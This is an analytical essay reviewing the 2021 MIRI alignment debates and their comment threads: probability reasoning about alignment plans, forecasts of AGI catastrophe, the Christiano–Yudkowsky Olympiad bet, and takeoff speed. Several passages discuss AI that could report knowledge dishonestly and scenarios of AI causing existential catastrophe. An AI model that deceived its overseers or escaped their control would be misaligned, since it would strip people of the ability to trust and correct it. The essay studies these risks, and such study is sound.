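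Shah described two procedures to make the disagreement precise. In the first, a person searches for a plan, describes plans by their features, and treats the features as independent. He agreed that this person will sometimes think they have found a solution when none exists, and will never make the opposite mistake. In the second, which he said was closer to his own, a person estimates how likely various facts about the world are, then multiplies the probabilities of the facts a given plan needs. Shah claimed that this procedure has no built-in tendency towards optimism.

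Vaniver tried the second procedure on whole numbers. Half of them are even and half are odd, so multiplying gives 25% for a number that is both, when the truth is zero. Shah replied with a number that is even and also divisible by 4. Multiplying gives 12.5%, but every multiple of 4 is even, so the truth is 25%. A standard identity, which nobody in the thread wrote out, covers both examples:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

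The last term, the covariance, is positive if A makes B more likely, negative if A makes B less likely, and zero if they are independent. Multiplying the two probabilities amounts to assuming it is zero. The covariances below are not from the thread.

| A number chosen at random from 1 to 100 | Product | Covariance | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd | 25% | −25% | 0% |
| Even and divisible by 4 | 12.5% | +12.5% | 25% |

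Vaniver still saw a bias. He argued that two conditions together can be less likely than either one alone, but can't be more likely than the likelier of them. This is true, and in fact they can't be more likely than the *less* likely of them. The exact limits are:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

But the product always lies within the same limits, so they don't show that it tends to be too high. If two conditions are each 90% likely (an example that is not from the thread), the product is 81% and the true probability is between 80% and 90%, so the product can be too low by up to nine points but too high by at most one. With ten conditions at 90% each, the product is about 35%, while the true probability could be anything from zero to 90%. Shah was right that multiplying can err in either direction. With this many conditions, it can also err by so much that the answer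 is nearly worthless unless one knows how the conditions are related.

Shah conceded that searching for a plan is different. Suppose somebody has ten alignment schemes and gives each a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one scheme works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten work only when the same fact about the world holds, and that fact has a 10% chance of being true, the probability is only 10%, the same as with one scheme. Shah gave the general formula and mentioned ten such schemes as an example of a mistake he doesn't make, but the 65% figure is not his.

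Choosing among plans creates a bias even when nobody makes that mistake. The thread doesn't calculate this bias, but a simple example shows it. Suppose ten plans each have a true 10% chance of success, and a researcher's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, independently of the others. The estimates are correct on average, but the researcher picks the plan that looks best. Unless all ten estimates are low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, the chosen plan has an estimate of 15%, one and a half times its true chance.

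This is the best argument for Vaniver's view, because people put forward the plans that look best to them. It is a reason to mark down a favourite plan, but much less of a reason to mark down an overall P(doom) reached without choosing a plan first, which is how Shah described his own reasoning. A pessimist who thinks of many ways for a plan to fail and keeps the most convincing one will make the same error in the other direction.

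### Cultured meat and OpenAI Five

Both men also gave examples from real technology. Vaniver's was an analysis of plans to grow meat in vats. By his account, some of the criteria for a profitable factory favor bigger vats and others favor smaller ones. Forecasters saw that each criterion could be improved and projected large gains on all of them, which would require vats that were both much bigger and much smaller. Engineers can sometimes escape such a conflict, for instance by using zeolites, minerals whose many tiny holes fit a huge surface into a small volume. Vaniver thought no such trick was available here, because both sets of criteria depended on volume.

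Shah admitted that his method would give too hopeful an answer if he didn't know about the conflict. His counterexample was OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the team video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in 2019. Success seemed to require long-term planning, teamwork, an understanding of cause and effect, guesses about parts of the map that the player can't see, and a way to handle an enormous number of possible moves. Given this list, people thought it very unlikely that one algorithm would do it all. According to Shah, even OpenAI expected to need a special method that plans at several levels. But a standard learning algorithm was enough, with some adjustments to the rewards and some random variation in the training games.

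Both examples are informative because the cause of the covariance is clear in each. Changing the size of the vat improves some criteria and worsens others, so the covariance is negative. In Dota, one training process improved all the skills at once, so the covariance was positive. Which example applies to alignment depends on whether the things that make an AI useful also make it dangerous. Yudkowsky thinks they do, since he expects the planning ability that could save the world to be the same ability that could destroy it. Vaniver had a similar suspicion about how to get an AI to report honestly what it knows, a problem Christiano's group was studying. A friend had suggested starting training only from networks that contain an honest reporter. Vaniver wondered whether the parts needed to build an honest reporter might always be enough to build a dishonest one. He didn't know, and nobody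 in the exchange showed that useful and safe properties conflict in general.

When asked how he notices conflicts, Shah said that he thinks about pairs of facts together, fills in the details of some partly described worlds, and replaces facts that depend heavily on each other with ones that don't. For example, instead of asking what the world will look like in a given year, he might ask what it will look like a certain number of years before the critical period. He added that no human can fill in everything, so he will always miss some contradictions. In practice, this is quite close to what Soares and Wentworth recommended. They wanted people to check examples much more often, and in public.

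### When to change one's mind before the details arrive

Yudkowsky and people who agree with him sometimes say that any further details would shift their beliefs in one direction, so they may as well shift them now. For example, someone who has seen every hopeful plan so far fail on inspection might assume that the next one will fail too. A reader, probably the one who posts as Signer, asked how this could ever be sound Bayesian reasoning.

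In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger explained when this works. If at least one of A, B, C and D must be true, and each implies X, then X is true, and there is no need to find out which of the four holds. His example was somebody who vaguely hopes that one of their siblings will take out the rubbish. When they think about each sibling in turn, they remember that Alice is away for the night, Bob never does it, and Carol is busy with a class project.

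The logic is sound. A Bayesian's present probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, so anyone who expects details to lower their hopes should lower them at once. But the list of cases must be complete, and the possible ways of aligning an AI are hard to list, unlike the siblings in a family. Signer replied that people's main difficulty was narrowing down the options, not making the update. Suppose that the four cases cover only 80% of the probability (another figure that is not from the thread) and that X is certain in each of them. X could then have any probability from 80% to 100%, depending on the cases nobody has thought of.

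Signer had also suggested that someone might justify this kind of update by having made it many times and found that it usually worked. That is a reasonable way to learn, but it needs a record that both sides accept. Vaniver thought Yudkowsky had been right about many of the problems he found in other people's proposals, and compared those people to amateurs who invent their own encryption and then ask an expert to break it. Shah objected that he tries to break his own proposals, usually doesn't ask for Yudkowsky's diagnoses of what is wrong with them, and doesn't agree with those diagnoses. A proposal that Yudkowsky counts as another failure may therefore be one that Shah still thinks could work, and the two would draw opposite lessons from the same record.

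## What the debates achieved, and what later events have tested

By September 2021, while the conversations were still going on, the debate had changed Ngo's mind about politics much more than about the technical question at its centre. He wrote up his side that month, and MIRI published the document with other people's comments as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021). He now thought AI risk was higher than he had believed. The measures he hoped governments would take needed more competence and effort than he could justify expecting from them. But he found Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

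Yudkowsky also changed his mind about how much international cooperation it would take to control AI chips. Carl Shulman pointed out that the most advanced chips all come from one supply chain, which depends on a single maker of lithography machines, the Dutch company ASML. Yudkowsky then conceded that the cooperation needed might be on the scale of the First World War rather than the Second, as he had assumed. He still worried that other countries would copy the supply chain. Shulman guessed that if ASML and its suppliers vanished, the world would fail to replace them within two years but succeed within ten, and Yudkowsky thought that sounded reasonable.

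Ngo and Yudkowsky got stuck on the technical question, partly because Yudkowsky was withholding information. Ngo had complained that Yudkowsky offered no detailed account of what separates human minds from those of chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't publish a correct list of the abilities that systems like GPT-3 lacked, because winning the debate that way would do the world no good. Ngo apologised for assuming that he had no such account, and asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. Yudkowsky didn't answer in that exchange. His caution may have been wise, but it left Ngo and everyone else with no way to check the account.

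In a passage that Vaniver quoted in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky's intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible but couldn't support such strong conclusions. He thought the disagreement came from their different attitudes to high-level abstractions, which were hard to pin down and harder to resolve, and that more debate would run into the same obstacle. He suggested that people try to adopt Yudkowsky's perspective fully enough to rederive his conclusions themselves. They might then find new ways to explain those conclusions and clearer points of disagreement.

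Shah had been trying to do something similar. He wanted to acquire other people's underlying models rather than change his own P(doom), though he said that figure mattered to people choosing between causes, such as grantmakers. He thought that gaining a new model would probably be worth more than the rest of his work in a year, if he believed the model. Accepting Yudkowsky's would change his research completely, since it implies that the research is useless. Shah hadn't really expected to be converted, and he wasn't. He couldn't name a clear change in his beliefs, though he said he was bad at noticing such changes. He did claim that he could now pass for a supporter of Yudkowsky's view much better than before. Nobody tested this claim, but it is believable. The gain is modest for so many hours of argument.

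### Whether agreeing on the danger was enough

Signer wondered why the participants had bothered with the debates, since practically everyone involved seemed to put the chance that people keep scaling up AI and everybody dies above 5%. Signer thought this was already enough reason to work on global coordination. A 5% chance of eight billion people dying amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which supports Signer's view of the stakes.

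Bensinger asked what Signer meant by coordination and how much of the problem it would solve. He thought caring about the risk at all was a necessary but small step, because many decisions depend on other questions. He listed the questions that people in the field still seemed to disagree about a lot.

| Subject | Bensinger's open questions |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard is it, and is it hard in the way that writing a secure operating system that works first time is hard, or more like the engineering and logistics of the Manhattan Project? Which research directions and plans could work? |
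| Deployment | What should the first AGI systems be aligned to do? Should people plan for one large disruptive act, or for regulations and agreements that a few large actors adopt slowly? |
| Secrecy | How important is it to keep back ideas that would also make AI more capable? |
| Path to AGI | Is AGI a scaled-up GPT-3, or are key insights missing? How much do hardware, software and data limit progress? How far off is AGI, and how continuous will progress be? If a new approach replaces deep learning, will AGI come early or late in its life? Will there be warning shots (smaller disasters that alert people), and would they help? Can people choose between different paths? |
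| Actors | Will a large company, a startup, a university group or a government get there first? Should governments be involved, and can anyone get them to play a good part? |

Signer replied that organisations should not scale up a system that has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and should explain to everyone else why they shouldn't either. Signer argued that if this step was indispensable, it should come first, and that spreading even a less pessimistic model might do more good than reconciling the models of a few experts. The comment has no replies.

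Bensinger was right that agreeing on a 5% risk doesn't give people a shared plan. The participants already agreed that the risk was at least that high, yet Shah wanted a cheap alignment method that everyone would adopt, while Yudkowsky wanted something drastic. Signer's policy also needs somebody to decide which systems carry a 5% risk, and several of Bensinger's questions are about that. But Signer had noticed that the participants spent three months addressing people who were already worried. By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published a book calling for a halt, they were trying to persuade the general public as Signer had asked, though they argued from the pessimistic model.

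### Questions that Yudkowsky left open

Yudkowsky told a new doctoral student that he had no advice to give. Another reader, hath, then asked him to at least say what would work in the 10% of possible worlds that were not irreversibly doomed, but Yudkowsky didn't reply.

About a month later, on April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which comes close to answering hath's question. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should aim to die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. Doubling very small odds earns one point, whether they start at one in a thousand or one in a million, so useful work is still worth doing when success is very unlikely. He also warned people against assuming a convenient fact because they see no hope without it.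 Somebody who does this several times ends up planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. This warning is also a reason to distrust hath's question. The date let readers treat the post as a joke if they preferred, but its pessimism matched what he had been saying since the autumn.

Other questions to Yudkowsky in the thread also went unanswered. A. Mensch asked whether his view of the world was so coherent because he had taught himself instead of going to university. Vaniver asked how much more surprising it would be for AGI to turn out well than it was for nuclear weapons. Vaniver guessed that Yudkowsky in the 1930s would have given the world a 3–30% chance of coming through the nuclear age as well as it has, and that the Yudkowsky of the 2020s gave AGI something like 0.03–3%. Raymond Arnold asked Yudkowsky, Shah and Ngo whether pivotal acts mattered in themselves or were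 mostly shorthand for a level of ability. Shah answered, Ngo didn't, and a commenter replied for Yudkowsky using what they called "my Eliezer-model". When a reader, dxu, asked what a corrigible AI would do, hoping to hear from Yudkowsky in particular, other readers gave several conflicting definitions. Much of what the thread contains about Yudkowsky's views is therefore reconstruction by people who had read him closely.

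### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that would be settled by a set date. Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, based on an exchange the previous November. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and when he didn't revise this, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

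They were playing for credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving twice the rival's probability to what then happens:

If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI wins gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

Someone who trusted the two men equally would then trust Yudkowsky twice as much if there was a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much if there wasn't. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

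Yudkowsky won. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold. Google also reached gold. A prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano did better on a second prediction, in which he gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem. He had defined this in advance as problem 6, with exceptions for certain mixes of subject. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, but because that problem was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, problem 3 counted as the hardest under Christiano's rule, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. In 2025 the AI systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth. Christiano earned no credit for being right, because Yudkowsky had never given a figure to compare with his.

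The difference matters because the gold was slightly lucky. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved the year before, and that the sixth was significantly harder. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar Romanian contest described almost this result in 2022, writing that an AI given a suitable set of problems might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve a combinatorics problem in sixth place. But the commenter was thinking of programs with special routines for particular types of problem, and a gold is more impressive from a language model with more general abilities.

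Christiano had said beforehand that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, roughly doubling the odds of each. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that progress depends more on how much engineering effort people put in, and where they put it, than on slow, smooth improvement as models grow. But he also gave reasons why the bet was a weak test of his deeper disagreement with Yudkowsky. He expects progress to be continuous in crowded and economically important fields, and theorem-proving was neither. There was also almost no earlier trend to extrapolate.

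Those reservations look stronger than the update. Progress at the Olympiad was fast, but it came in visible steps. In April 2024 researchers reported a system that solved 27 of 30 past geometry problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist. DeepMind's systems reached the silver standard that July, and gold followed a year later. Christiano had said that a silver wouldn't surprise him. The gold result is decent evidence that his AI timelines were too long, but weak evidence that AI will arrive abruptly. One commenter on the bet said people tended to conflate these two questions because Christiano seemed to believe in both long timelines and a smooth takeoff.

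### Dates, risk and the shape of takeoff

The date in Shah's off-the-cuff "2030, 20%" has not yet arrived. In another reply he gave a 10% chance of "x-risky systems" by 2030, so by AGI he presumably meant AI capable of causing an existential catastrophe. If his 20% chance of catastrophe also applies to AGI that arrives before 2030, the two figures imply about a 2% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by then. Christiano's 25% by 2040 was for transformative AI, which people usually define by its effect on the economy and society, so the two men's forecasts are not directly comparable, though one person could easily hold both.

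The scoring rule from the Olympiad bet can measure how much the outcome in 2030 would favor one forecaster over another. Suppose another forecaster had given AGI by 2030 a 40% chance, compared with Shah's 10%. That forecaster would gain two bits on Shah if AGI arrives by then, and Shah would gain about 0.6 bits if it doesn't. Shah's 20% estimate of catastrophe is much harder to score, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to score it and Shah expected survival anyway.

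Yudkowsky's later writing makes Shah's 20% look more optimistic than it sounds. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought practically all the difficulty lay in getting below near-certain death, and that anyone who got that far could probably reduce the risk to under 5% with slightly more effort. By that standard, expecting a 20% risk from early AGI means expecting people to have solved most of the problem. The two men's disagreement is almost entirely about what is achievable rather than how much risk they would tolerate.

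AI had mastered chess, Go and protein folding while being much less general than people had thought necessary. In a September 2021 document, Ngo predicted that this pattern would continue until after AI was better than people at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research, and his prediction has held up well. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". Both men therefore allowed for AI that proves famous theorems, so AI's success in mathematics isn't evidence for one view over the other. Yudkowsky set the limit at designing tiny machines that could be built by factories made of proteins, which no AI has done.

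Science is a better test of Yudkowsky's view than mathematics. In the logs, he thought that successors to GPT-3 with the same design but more layers and more training were unlikely to write correct science papers soon. If a system did learn to, he thought its training had probably taken it past the point where it was safely shallow. AI now produces correct new research without having taken over, which counts somewhat against him, though its training is more elaborate than he was picturing.

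Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about whether a sharp jump is coming. Yudkowsky's main example was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar. Ngo explained the gap by culture. Chimpanzees evolved without a growing stock of knowledge to learn from, so evolution never selected them for using it. He argued that AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so they can't repeat that jump. Shulman answered that there could be others. A mind that makes fewer mistakes per step can carry out much longer chains of reasoning, which might disproportionately improve its programming or management, and AI systems might develop a culture of their own that people couldn't share.

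The arithmetic supports Shulman on the first point. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so about 90% of the time. (The figures are not his.) A steady fall in the error rate can therefore look like a sudden gain in ability to someone who sees only whether the whole task succeeded. Gradual and abrupt progress are harder to tell apart than either side's slogans suggest, and so far the record fits both views. AI has improved in visible steps, as Christiano and Ngo expected, but Yudkowsky predicts that the jump will come with a kind of system he thought nobody yet knew how to build.

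The two sides looked for a more direct test. Yudkowsky named some things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. That would take growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano was happy to bet on it. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, because that would leave no time for four years of fast growth. Christiano admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly collect until just before the end of the world.
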